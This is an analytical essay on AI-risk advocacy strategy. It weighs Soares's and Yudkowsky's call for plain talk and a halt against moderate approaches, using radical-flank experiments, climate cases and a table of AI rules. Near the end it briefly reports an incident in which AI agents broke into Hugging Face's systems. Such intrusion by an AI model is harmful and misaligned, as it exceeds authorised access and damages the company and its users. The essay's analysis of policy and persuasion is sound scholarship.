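Soares came close to the second belief in the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thought the effect of SB 1047, the California bill his friend had helped draft, was between neutral and quite bad. He argued that its supporters, by asking for little more than annual safety reports, had implied that such reports could deal with most of the problem and that nobody could talk about AI killing everyone and be taken seriously. Another participant, who also knew people who had worked on the bill, thought it would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, though by much less than was needed. Both thought the bill was too weak, but they disagreed about whether a weak bill makes a strong one harder to get, which no one has measured.

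### Soares's case for saying it plainly

People regularly told Soares that he was an idealist who loved the truth too much to admit that honesty has political drawbacks. He wrote *A case for courage* in 2025 to show that these drawbacks are smaller than they think. He argued that people are good at reading social cues, so listeners treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it and take it seriously if the speaker does. He also thought that advocates should speak with more authority, because Nobel laureates, heads of AI laboratories and the most cited researchers in the field have said that the danger is real.

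By "courage" he meant naming what one thinks is the real problem, which he said was compatible with good manners. He considered it courageous to say that the race towards superintelligence is ridiculously risky and that humanity should not be running it. He thought it cowardly for someone who believes this to say instead that everybody can agree it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make biological weapons, or that the risk deserves attention "even if" the chance is very small, when the speaker thinks the chance is large. Another commenter objected to the "even if" argument on practical grounds, saying that people hear so many appeals to tiny chances of enormous disasters that they have learned to ignore them.

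Soares's best story is about a dinner with an elected official, which he later dated to late 2024. He had urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest of them suggested that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that," and described AI systems that improve themselves, become superintelligent and wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The guests had softened their message for someone who was already more worried than they sounded. The story shows that hedging can waste a meeting, but not that plain speech changes minds, because the official held these views before anybody at the table had expressed them.

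His other main evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. People they reached through distant personal connections, including the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry, also mostly responded well. Soares also reported that few of the famous people they emailed unsolicited replied, and that most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. None of the members of Congress who had praised the book in private would endorse it in public.

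The friend who helped write SB 1047 thought that it had failed because it was slightly too controversial, and that a weaker bill might have become law. Soares pointed to how two Republicans had talked about AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz had warned that it would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance had said that it would entrench the large technology companies and keep out new ones. Both were talking about an ordinary young industry and the firms that might capture its regulators, not answering a claim about extinction. Soares thought this was natural, because people who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to propose annual reports, and listeners can tell when something is "fishy."

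The remarks fit his account, but they would also fit many others. Politicians who dislike regulation bring up China and the burden on small firms whatever reasons a bill's sponsors give, and might have done so even if the first line of SB 1047 had mentioned extinction. One commenter asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger. The companies and investors lobbying against it surely would not have. Soares answered that he had no firm view on whether a blunter bill would have been more likely to pass. He recalled telling the drafters that it would be less likely to pass but would do more good to the public conversation, though he allowed that hindsight might have made him remember his advice as better than it was. On that account, honesty would have reduced the bill's chances, and he thought the tradeoff worthwhile.

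### Selected cases

Several readers thought the endorsements proved less than Soares hoped. A moderator who featured the essay on the site, and who regretted having been too cautious in the past, still found it only moderately convincing, because a lot of effort had probably gone into getting strong quotations and the sample was not representative. Another participant replied that the endorsements would have been surprising even if Soares had picked only the best, since such endorsements are usually impossible to find. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks no respectable person would praise such a book, but it doesn't show much about how common the praise is. The people with the power to pass a law were among the least willing to praise the book publicly.

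Timing is a bigger obstacle to applying this evidence to Yudkowsky's article. Soares's friend pointed out that courage had worked in 2025, which does not mean that it would have worked in 2023. A commenter who had helped write a report, mostly in 2023, remembered strong resistance behind the scenes to printing "extinction" or even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). The commenter agreed with Soares about the present but thought honesty and effectiveness had conflicted two years earlier. Someone else believed opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares accepted part of this, but said he had been meeting congressional staff since the summer of 2023 and that their reactions then were a large part of why he proposed the book to Yudkowsky.

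A former member of PauseAI offered some evidence that a softer message can also fail. This campaigner had expected people who joined for other reasons, such as copyright, to start worrying about extinction. The organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright did little better. After about a year, the campaigner decided that PauseAI should lead with the threat of extinction in everything it did. The campaigner did not report trying that message on the same artists, who might have ignored it too.

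Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote that "radicals often hurt the causes they espouse" and can delay a reform that later generations approve of. He named animal rights, climate change and Palestine as examples but gave no evidence about them. He was objecting to hostility towards AI developers, not to calls for a halt. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller had urged people to call the developers evil and ostracise them, and the discussion had drifted to comparisons with Nazis. Miller denied being a radical. He said his estimate of the danger matched that of the heads of the AI companies, and that risking extinction for the promise of a utopia was the radical position.

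### Stating a danger and demanding a halt

Most of Soares's evidence concerns how people talk about the danger or respond to hearing about it, and little of it concerns how they react to the proposed halt. The official at the dinner talked about superintelligence and did not ask for a treaty. Many of the people reached through personal connections said the issue was important and others should be discussing it, which someone who opposes a halt could also say. One commenter strongly agreed that people should not sound ashamed of their concerns but rejected the claim in the book's title. The commenter suggested that people could say with equal confidence that the threat is real and society should do more about it.

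Vance came closest to addressing the remedy itself. After he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, an interviewer asked whether the American government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Some of Soares's friends found this discouraging, but Soares was encouraged that Vance had engaged with the question instead of treating AI as just another industry. Soares was right that the answer was serious, but it concerned a pause by one country. A global halt is supposed to remove the worry that China would carry on, so Vance's reply doesn't show what he would think of one.

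A person can also accept the danger and still think that a halt would make things worse. In the discussion under *A case for courage*, one commenter who put the chance of catastrophe nearer 25 per cent than 90 could not honestly say "this should stop," because a coalition united only by wanting to stop AI might bring about something worse. The commenter compared such a coalition to Iranian leftists who were right that the Shah's rule should end but had not considered what would replace it. Other participants considered the lives that a delay might lose. Somewhat under one per cent of living people die each year, and advanced AI might find cures for ageing and disease. A person who cares only about people now alive might therefore accept a year's delay only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about one percentage point. The participant who set out this rule did not accept its premise,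 because extinction would also destroy every future generation. Another replied that even on that premise a delay of about ten years before building vastly superhuman AI would probably be worthwhile, though the much longer pause that MIRI often discusses would not. The case against a halt therefore depends heavily on how long the halt would last and how likely catastrophe is, and advocates of a halt have to argue about both.

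### Moderate work and moderate beliefs

In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research claimed that working with AI companies makes it easier to have accurate beliefs. He had in mind moderates who deal mainly with these companies, though he acknowledged that the word could also cover people who seek small changes in government policy. Company staff know a lot about AI, so they notice when he is bluffing and attack the weak points in his arguments. He can add caveats without losing his audience, he expects to learn from the people he talks to, and he can see whether they do the specific things he asks for. Radicals mostly address politicians and a public that know little about the subject. They have to win attention, and they often cannot tell whether an official who claims to agree with them really does. Shlegeris thought that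 many radicals had become careless thinkers who repeated slogans.

Shlegeris had not settled his overall view. He was excited about many radical projects, and he said that working inside an AI company poses substantial risks to a person's judgment. He described the companies as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world" out of ignorance, greed and personal ambition.

Yudkowsky replied that the pressure to sound reasonable distorts what people believe. He pointed to people at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, whose median estimate for human-level AI before ChatGPT was around 2050, and to a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent. In his view, such people are "selected to believe nice-sounding moderate things," and those who follow the evidence end up looking extreme. He added that people who enjoy being extremists go wrong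 too. He had also said that Carlsmith gave only an 80 per cent chance that anyone would even try to build AI that pursues goals. Others pointed out that this figure was the chance of strong incentives to build a more narrowly defined kind of system, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky was attacking moderate beliefs while Shlegeris had defended moderate strategies, and that a person can have one without the other. This commenter held many unusual political opinions but voted for whichever party's candidate seemed less bad at the time. Shlegeris is another example, since he believes that the companies are heading for disaster but spends his time suggesting inexpensive improvements to them. Someone else doubted that beliefs and strategies could be separated so easily in AI, and suspected that a person who followed the evidence there would not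 arrive at moderate beliefs.

The distinction removes part of the charge of dishonesty. An advocate who asks for a testing rule misleads people only if they hide that they expect a catastrophe and that testing is just what they think they can get. Shlegeris listed as an advantage of his work that he can say most of his more provocative things in private to the people who need to hear them. This may well help him think, but it leaves lawmakers and the public with a less alarming picture than his own, which is what Soares objects to.

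Neither man's argument settles whether a halt is a good idea. Shlegeris may be right that moderates get better feedback, but that feedback is on questions such as which precaution a company will pay for. It does little to test a claim about what superintelligence would do, and another reader compared relying on it to searching for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Yudkowsky may be right that some moderates forecast badly, but that does not show that his own forecast is correct.

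### What sincerity does to the bargaining claim

If an official stops listening to a moderate because of the airstrike line, the moderate loses that audience whether or not Yudkowsky meant it. But his sincerity affects what advice makes sense. Telling him to ask for less means telling him to recommend a policy that he expects to end in everyone's death. He could take advice about where to publish, how to explain enforcement, or which sentences opponents will quote. He could also support milder rules, as long as he did not call them enough. Soares suggested that an advocate could tell a senator plainly what they believe, offer to discuss the reasons, and propose working together in the meantime wherever their interests overlap. A commenter noted that climate activists already do something similar when they demand an end to most carbon emissions and also support subsidies for solar power.

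This mostly defeats the bargaining claim in its ordinary sense. If Congress passed an audit law to satisfy Yudkowsky, he would still demand a halt. Lawmakers could settle with the moderates instead, but the moderates cannot make him stop, so the settlement would reduce conflict less than settlements usually do.

Anchoring could still make licensing seem like a smaller request, however firmly Yudkowsky holds his position, because it does not depend on anyone's willingness to compromise. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, a number from a wheel of fortune moved people's estimates although nobody had offered it as a serious answer. Moderates who welcomed the effect too openly might spoil it, since a lawmaker who suspects that the demand for a halt is a tactic will expect its backers to accept less and will take it less seriously. A lawmaker who knows that Yudkowsky will not accept less has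 to decide whether he is right.

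## Whether a radical demand alone changes how people see moderates

Levin and Akash based their argument on what officials had told them. Experimenters can measure such reactions directly, at least among the public. They randomly assign people to read about either a radical group or a milder one, then ask everyone to rate the same moderate group. If the two sets of readers rate the moderates differently, the cause is either what they read or chance, and statistics can show how much of the difference chance could explain.

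Yudkowsky's article combined a radical goal with an ordinary tactic. In many movements, the people with the most extreme goals also use the most extreme tactics, so it is seldom possible to tell from history which the public is reacting to. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) varied goals and tactics separately in the experiments reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. These experiments are more relevant to the halt demand than research on militant or armed groups is, although they did not concern AI.

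### Two experiments that separated goals from tactics

Simpson and colleagues recruited 2,772 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first experiment, 1,116 of them read about two groups in the animal rights movement. In the second, 1,656 read about two groups in the climate movement. The researchers told participants that the descriptions came from the organisations' own materials and from media coverage.

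In the animal rights experiment, some participants first read about Americans Against Animal Cruelty, which wanted better conditions on factory farms and encouraged people to eat less meat. Others read about No Animals for Food, which wanted to "completely end human consumption of animals" and all use of animal products. The activists' methods varied independently of these goals. In the peaceful version, they marched and held teach-ins. In the radical version, they blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices and poured blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases they advocated violence against farmers and meat producers.

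Everyone then read the same description of a third group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, which held demonstrations to make the public aware of how farms treat animals. Participants rated how radical this group was, how much they identified with it and how much they supported it.

The climate experiment followed the same plan with a few improvements. The first group was called Climate Action Today for every participant, in case the different names in the earlier experiment had influenced people. Its moderate goal was to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years, and its radical goal was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. The radical activists had damaged fossil fuel companies' property and thrown stones and bottles at employees' cars. The moderate group, Global Warming Warning, educated the public, lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and demonstrated peacefully.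 The researchers registered their analysis and two opposing predictions in advance, that radicals would help the moderates and that radicals would harm them. Registering these in advance makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

The one-year deadline is a reasonable stand-in for a halt, since either policy would abruptly end something that large companies depend on. But ending fossil fuel use in a year would disrupt the lives of nearly all the experiment's participants, while halting large training runs would at first affect few people outside the AI industry.

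Average support for the moderate group came out as follows.

| What participants had read about the other group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate goal, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Radical goal, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Moderate goal, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical goal, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.80 |

Radical tactics increased support for the moderates in both experiments. In the climate experiment, support rose from 69.31 to 73.15 across both kinds of goal (P = 0.005). If tactics made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about five times in a thousand. In the animal rights experiment, support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 (P = 0.019). Radical goals had no clear effect on support in either experiment (P = 0.707 for climate and 0.717 for animal rights).

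The other ratings fit a contrast effect. People who had read about radical tactics thought the moderates less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. Radical goals had little of this effect. In the climate experiment, participants who had read about peaceful activists rated the radicalness of the moderates' agenda at 23.42 out of 100 if those activists wanted a 15-year phase-out, and at 22.87 if they wanted a phase-out within a year. The one exception was in the animal rights experiment, where radical goals made people identify more with the moderates (P = 0.011). Identification also rose in the larger climate experiment, but by an amount that chance could easily explain (P = 0.170).

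Anchoring, which Johnston had cited as a reason to expect a radical demand to help moderates, cannot explain the gains. Simpson and colleagues asked participants the same questions about both groups, one after the other. Participants who anchored on their first answers would have rated the moderates close to the radicals, which would have looked like guilt by association, but the researchers found the opposite.

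Participants noticed the radical goals, which cut support for the radical group itself from 4.46 to 2.53 in the animal rights experiment, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused. Radical goals also strongly reduced support for the radical climate group and people's willingness to act on its behalf. If the public saw an AI halt the same way, Yudkowsky's demand would have reduced support for his own side and had little effect on support for moderates.

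### How large an effect the experiments could have missed

The P value of 0.707 is easy to overinterpret because the test averages over peaceful and radical tactics, and Yudkowsky broke no law. The closest comparison to his article is between the two groups who read about peaceful climate activists. The moderates scored 68.44 among those who read about the moderate goal and 70.19, or 1.75 points higher, among those who read about the radical goal.

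How precise is that figure? The arithmetic in the next few paragraphs is not Simpson and colleagues' own. It uses their published averages and standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers vary) and assumes that the participants split evenly among the four versions, which makes about 414 people in each. The standard error of the gap is then

√(28.64²/414 + 27.01²/414) ≈ 1.93 points.

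The 95 per cent interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about -2 to +5.5. The assumption of equal groups seems safe, because it reproduces the published test statistic for tactics almost exactly (7.93 against 7.92).

Radical tactics, which included throwing stones at cars, raised support by 3.84 points, well inside that interval. The experiment therefore did not show that a radical goal helps moderates, but it could not rule out an equally large effect. If the goal had raised support by 3.84 points, a comparison of this size would have detected it only about half the time.

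In the animal rights experiment, the corresponding averages were 4.90 and 5.12. With about 279 people in each group, the interval on this 0.22-point gap runs from roughly -0.06 to +0.50. The gap is almost as large as the 0.24-point overall effect of tactics on support. But when the activists were already using radical tactics, support for the moderates was slightly lower with the radical goal (5.17) than without it (5.32), so the two differences nearly cancelled out in the published average.

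If radical goals have the same effect whether tactics are peaceful or extreme, the average is the better estimate because it uses all participants' answers. In the climate experiment, the average effect is about half a point, with an interval from -2.2 to +3.2, which excludes an effect as large as that of tactics. If the effect of goals depends on tactics, only the peaceful comparison applies to the halt demand. The published tests for such a difference gave P values of 0.064 for animal rights and 0.366 for climate, so the data don't settle which estimate to use.

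The difference in radicalness was also larger for tactics than for goals. Climate participants rated the peaceful tactics at about 26 out of 100 for radicalness and the radical ones at 72, a difference of 46 points. The difference for goals was only 26 points, because participants already saw the 15-year phase-out as fairly radical. If support for the moderates rose in proportion to how radical the other group seemed, the radical goal should have added about two points, and with peaceful activists it added 1.75. Goals may have seemed to have a weaker effect than tactics partly because the experimenters chose goals that differed less in radicalness.

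The same intervals are more informative about harm, because they make losses as large as the gains from radical tactics unlikely. A radical goal with peaceful tactics might have lowered ratings of the moderates by two points out of 100 in the climate experiment, or by a small fraction of a point out of seven in the animal rights one. This is evidence against the strongest form of Levin's fear, that a radical proposal discredits everyone who shares the cause, but only for people who can see that the moderates are a different group.

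### When people cannot keep the groups apart

Participants read about two organisations with different names, one shortly after the other, and answered separate questions about each. Simpson and colleagues acknowledged that this design favours contrast. They thought that if more time had passed, participants might have let their impression of the radicals affect their judgment of the moderates. A congressional aide who had laughed about the airstrike line in March and met a campaigner for model testing in June would have had that longer gap.

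No one in the experiments tried to present the moderates and radicals as one group either. The researchers expected that moderates who openly distanced themselves from radicals would gain more support than those in the experiments had, and that opponents could shrink or reverse the gain by convincing the public that the two groups were the same. One result suggested that some guilt by association was already present. Participants who read about radical tactics thought that other people would approve of the moderates, and this seemed to raise their own support. Once the researchers allowed for this expected approval, the remaining effect of radical tactics in the climate experiment was negative. They treated this analysis as suggestive, because people may assume that others share their opinions.

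*They're going too far* tested the effect of distancing in an experiment with 1,407 adults in Austria, who matched the population in age, gender and region. A radical flank raised support for a moderate climate group, but only when the moderates actively distanced themselves from the radicals' actions instead of endorsing them. The moderates then seemed less radical, and people identified with them more. This experiment also concerned tactics such as vandalism, but it gives some reason to doubt that moderates benefit automatically from a radical flank. The Future of Life Institute's staff had only partly distanced themselves from Yudkowsky.

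Most other recent work also concerns disruptive or violent tactics. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found in *The Radical Flank* that a partly violent flank raised support for moderates in one of two experiments. Social Change Lab linked growing awareness of Just Stop Oil's motorway blockade in Britain to support for Friends of the Earth, but not to support for climate policies.

That last distinction also applies to Simpson and colleagues' results, which measured support for an organisation. When they asked about broader aims, such as climate policies or eating less meat, radical tactics made no difference. The moderates in the AI debate want laws, and a movement's moderate wing can become more popular without increasing support for the laws it proposes.

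The effect of radical tactics did not depend on whether participants were Republicans, Democrats or independents, though conservatives might be expected to lump all activists together. Officials may still react differently from the public. Russell Train, who headed the US Environmental Protection Agency in the 1970s, thanked God for David Brower, a combative leader of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Brower, he said, "makes it so easy for the rest of us to be reasonable." The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate* gives the remark as an example of contrast, but the remark is a quip by a sympathetic official. *The Radical Flank Revisited* (Grandy and Hiatt, 2023), a study of opposition to American hydroelectric plants between 1987 and 2019, provides better evidence that an official's situation matters. A mixture of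 radical and moderate tactics worked against the companies when regulators had wide discretion, and in their favour when regulators had little.

### Extreme policies on a list

A legislator may also encounter a radical demand as one option in a briefing paper, without activists promoting it. The political scientist Gabor Simonovits tested a similar situation in six survey experiments published in 2017. Respondents considered a moderate liberal policy and a moderate conservative policy on the same issue. Some also saw an extreme policy on one side, and in the last experiment some saw extreme policies on both sides. Respondents ranked the options, and in the first four experiments they also placed the policies and their own views on a common scale.

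Adding an extreme policy made the moderate policy on the same side look more centrist, and more people preferred it. Simonovits found no sign that people's own views on the issue had changed.

Suppose a voter places herself at 5 on a scale from 0 (no rules on AI) to 10 (the strictest rules imaginable). She places voluntary standards at 3 and licensing at 8, so she prefers voluntary standards because they are closer to her own view. Then she reads about a call for a worldwide halt. Licensing now seems less strict to her, and she places it at 6.5. It is now 1.5 away from her, while voluntary standards are still 2 away, so she switches to licensing, though she is no more worried about AI than before.

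Simonovits's result is the best experimental support for the idea that a halt demand could help through contrast. It may differ from Simpson and colleagues' result for goals because the two designs asked people to do different things. Simonovits's respondents compared rival policies directly, while Simpson and colleagues' participants judged whole organisations. Those participants rated the moderate organisations as hardly radical to begin with, at around 20 out of 100 in the climate experiment, which left little room for them to look milder. A plan to license large AI training runs probably had more room in 2023, when few politicians had considered anything like it.

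Simonovits's design also largely excludes guilt by association, the main way a radical demand could harm moderates, because an option on a questionnaire has no author whose reputation could affect anyone else's. The experiments therefore measured contrast with little chance of that harm. Respondents also ranked the policies immediately after reading them. Simonovits ran several small experiments instead of one with greater statistical power, to check that the result did not depend on a particular issue or sample. The size of the effect differed between samples, and Simonovits could not tell whether this was because Mechanical Turk workers leaned to the left or because they read surveys more attentively.

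The shift also cannot change the choice of people whose views are already far to one side. A libertarian who places herself at 0 will prefer voluntary standards wherever licensing appears to fall on the scale. The example also assumes that the voter sees a halt as simply more of what licensing offers, so that both fit on a single scale. The anchoring argument had the same weakness. Even if she does see them that way, some people in the AI debate are at the other end of the scale and want no rules at all, and by the same reasoning their demand makes voluntary standards look more central. The net effect on licensing would depend on which extreme she hears about more often.

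### McKibben's call for divestment

Outside the laboratory, the closest case of a radical goal comes from climate politics. In 2012 the activist Bill McKibben called the fossil fuel industry a "rogue industry" and the chief enemy of civilisation's survival in Rolling Stone. His organisation, 350.org, helped students press universities to sell their investments in fossil fuel companies. Earlier campaigners had mostly asked for limits on carbon across all industries, but McKibben wanted to take away one industry's social licence, the public's willingness to let it operate.

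Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, who study business and the environment, examined how the debate developed in the press. They analyzed about 42,000 articles on climate change published in 300 newspapers between 2011 and 2015, according to the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*. They used text-analysis software to map the network of people and issues in the articles and tracked how central each one was. In the kind of measure they used, an issue scores highly if it is connected to other high-scoring issues.

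Divestment had little effect on the companies' share prices, but milder ideas gained ground in the network. Scores for issues the researchers classed as liberal, including severe weather and carbon pollution, rose by 97 per cent on average, and the score for a carbon tax rose by 134 per cent. According to their account, quoted by Roberts (2017) in *The McKibben effect*, McKibben's campaign was on the edge of the network until the second half of 2012, then rose sharply into 2013 together with the liberal issues. Both stayed above their earlier level despite a slump between late 2014 and mid-2015.

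Schifeling and Hoffman called this a positive radical flank effect, but their measure makes that hard to establish. They treated an issue as central if journalists connected it with many others, so an editorial attacking a carbon tax could make the tax more central just as one supporting it could. The result is evidence about attention, the second of the four ways Yudkowsky's demand could have helped. It does not show that readers came to like a carbon tax or thought better of moderate environmental groups.

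Other events could also explain the timing. Hurricane Sandy struck New York and New Jersey in October 2012, and Barack Obama announced a plan to cut carbon pollution in June 2013. Either could have increased news coverage of severe weather or carbon pollution without McKibben. Hoffman said that few journalists had been writing about cap-and-trade, a system of tradable pollution permits, before the divestment campaign. But the House of Representatives had passed a cap-and-trade bill in 2009, which then failed in the Senate. The data begin in 2011, soon after that defeat, so part of the later rise in coverage may have been a recovery. Schifeling and Hoffman had no comparable country or issue without a figure like McKibben to show what would have happened anyway.

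Roberts added that American climate politics was unusual because Republicans mostly rejected any action on the climate. Almost every policy response therefore counted as liberal, and a radical could advance a wide range of ideas along with his own. He also noted that the data end in 2015, before Donald Trump's election, so they cannot show whether the change lasted.

The researchers found much less effect from the radical demand in Naomi Klein's book *This Changes Everything* (2014), which blamed climate change on capitalism itself. They suggested that mainstream institutions could restate McKibben's demand in their own terms but could not do the same with Klein's. If governments limited carbon emissions, companies would have to leave much of their coal and oil in the ground, and investors could lose money. The financial press wrote about these "stranded assets", and even the governor of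 the Bank of England took up the issue.

Yudkowsky's demand has features of both. An official could turn his ceiling on computing power into a threshold above which companies must report a training run. A mild version of closing all the large GPU clusters is much harder to find. But the explanation rests on one radical who seemed to succeed and one who did not, and they differed in other ways too. McKibben had students campaigning on campuses for years, while Klein had written a book, which is more like Yudkowsky's magazine article.

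### Whether the airstrike clause acts as a goal or a tactic

Simpson and colleagues' results would apply differently to the halt demand if the airstrike clause counted as a tactic. In their animal rights experiment, the radical tactics included advocating violence, blocking traffic, and pouring blood on trucks. A reader who knew only the headline about destroying a data center might put Yudkowsky in that category. The relevant participants would then be those who read about a group with both a radical goal and radical tactics. In the climate experiment, these participants rated the moderates at 72.80, compared with 68.44 among those who had read about neither.

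There are good reasons to doubt that the sentence that embarrassed so many of Yudkowsky's sympathisers made moderates more popular, as this reading implies. The experimental activists had taken action as well as advocating violence, so the results cannot show what advocacy does alone. In the climate experiment, the radical tactics were all acts, and Yudkowsky had committed no such acts.

However, the researchers suspect they got these results because people outside a movement pay more attention to its tactics, which have already happened, than to its goals, which an organisation can word to look good. The strike on a rogue data center had not happened, and a reader of the full article would have seen it as part of the goal. For that reader, the relevant comparison is the peaceful one, in which the experiments found no clear effect.

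Many people never read the full article, however. Simpson and colleagues noted that people who know only a movement's goals may guess its tactics, and vice versa. Someone who knows only the headline may therefore think Yudkowsky used a tactic he never used. That mistake could help or harm a group that wants licensing, depending on whether the reader sees the group as Yudkowsky's rival or his colleague. A slogan about "doomers" presents them as colleagues.

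An experimenter could separate these possibilities by varying only the enforcement clause. Three groups would read about a treaty enforced by inspections, economic sanctions or airstrikes respectively, and a fourth would see only the headline. If the headline changed opinions of moderate groups and the full text did not, most of the effect would come from what people had wrongly inferred.

### The missing experiment on AI

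No published experiment appears to have shown people a demand for a global AI halt and then measured their support for moderate rules. Several researchers have come close, but each left out a necessary part.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports that participants who were told about deceptive uses of AI in elections were more likely than others to support a complete halt to AI development and use. They also wanted stricter oversight of AI in elections. In one control group, which did not receive this information, 39 per cent of Republicans and 28 per cent of Democrats supported a halt. Participants could choose a halt after reading about a danger, but a test of a flank effect would require them to read about the halt first.

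*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI down separately from support for banning advanced AI. One question was about a global ban on data centers large enough to train systems smarter than humans, which is close to what Yudkowsky asked for. A researcher could use such a survey to test for a contrast effect by asking half the respondents about the ban first and the other half about the slowdown first. If a slowdown seems more reasonable in contrast to a ban, support for it would be higher among those asked about the ban first.

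Another type of study on AI governance asks people to choose between policy packages. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents compared pairs of proposals that differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. A halt was not among the options. Adding it to some of the choices would make the design similar to Simonovits's.

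The timing of an experiment would also matter. Engagious (2026), a consultancy, tested messages about AI risk on focus groups in July and August 2026. Between rounds, it removed references to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's head Dario Amodei from its script and added an account of a recent incident in which AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in the first round then seemed real, though most participants had not previously heard of the incident. Focus groups are small, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. But if one news story can change how people respond to a warning, the demand for a halt may have affected readers differently in March 2023 than it would now.

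Public support for moderate regulation may also already be too high for contrast with a halt to raise it much. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, 78 per cent of voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation, and 14 per cent preferred no regulation. The contrast might have more effect on support for a disputed measure such as licensing, or on how strongly people care about regulation.

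A convincing test would need more participants than Simpson and colleagues had. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they found for radical tactics requires about 800 people per group. Two groups could show whether a peaceful halt demand changes support for licensing. A third could read the demand with the airstrike clause, and a fourth could also see an opponent's advertisement that treats everyone worried about AI as one camp, for a total of 3,200 people. That is affordable for a survey of the public. But Congress has only 535 members, so even if all of them took part, an experimenter could not measure an effect this small on the people who vote on the bills.

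## Whether moderate AI rules followed because of the demand

Governments have adopted many moderate AI rules since March 2023. No experiment can show whether they did so because of Yudkowsky's article, but researchers can examine who drafted particular measures, what the drafters knew and what worried them. These are the main measures, with their status in early October 2026.

| Date | Measure | What it asks | State in October 2026 |
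|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven companies promise to test models before release, guard them against theft and label synthetic content | Voluntary, with no penalty for a breach |
| 30 October 2023 | US executive order on AI | Developers report very large training runs, large computing clusters and safety test results | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit, Britain | Nothing binding; 28 countries and the EU sign a declaration on the risks of advanced AI | Britain's testing institute still operates, under a new name |
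| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Makers document their models; makers of the most powerful ones also assess severe risks and report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025; the Act allows fines from August 2026 |
| August 2025 | Illinois law on AI therapy | Nobody may offer therapy by AI in place of a licensed professional | In force |
| 29 September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Large developers publish safety plans, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
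| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| 1 January 2026 | Illinois law on AI in employment, passed in 2024 | Employers may not use AI that discriminates, and must tell workers when they use it | In force |

People who credit the article with a success often fail to distinguish between officials discussing the danger, somebody proposing a moderate rule, and a legislature passing a rule that companies have to obey. Reporters and the press secretary discussed extinction at the White House one day after the article appeared. Three and a half years later, Congress had passed no general law on the most advanced AI. Proposals can also fail before becoming law, as California's SB 1047 did when the governor vetoed it in 2024.

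### How to trace a cause

Political scientists call this kind of investigation process tracing. If the article caused a measure, the measure must have come later, and its drafters must have known of the demand, at least secondhand. The measure should also address the fear Yudkowsky raised, that AI could escape human control, and it should be hard to explain without the article.

Timing, knowledge and content are mostly useful for ruling out measures as results of the demand. On 31 March 2023, two days after the article appeared, Italy's data protection authority announced an order that led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country. The order fits the demand in timing but not in content, because the authority's stated reasons were a leak of users' data on 20 March, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, and the lack of age checks. The Illinois laws on therapy and employment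 also don't match it in content, since legislators there were worried about bad counselling and unfair hiring.

A measure can also pass these three tests even if the article had no effect on it, because both may stem from Yudkowsky's earlier work. Some people who worked on AI policy in 2023 had long since absorbed the worry from him or from others he had influenced. If one of them drafted a reporting rule that year, his earlier work might have shaped the rule even if the TIME article did not. Isolating the article's effect therefore means comparing what happened with a 2023 in which Yudkowsky had the same career but TIME never printed his demand.

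### What else happened that spring

Anything governments did about AI from June 2023 onwards came after several events, of which the Future of Life Institute's open letter was only one. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the letter followed at the end of March. On 1 May the public learned that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic met Joe Biden and Kamala Harris that month, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, and Sam Altman asked the Senate for government intervention. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

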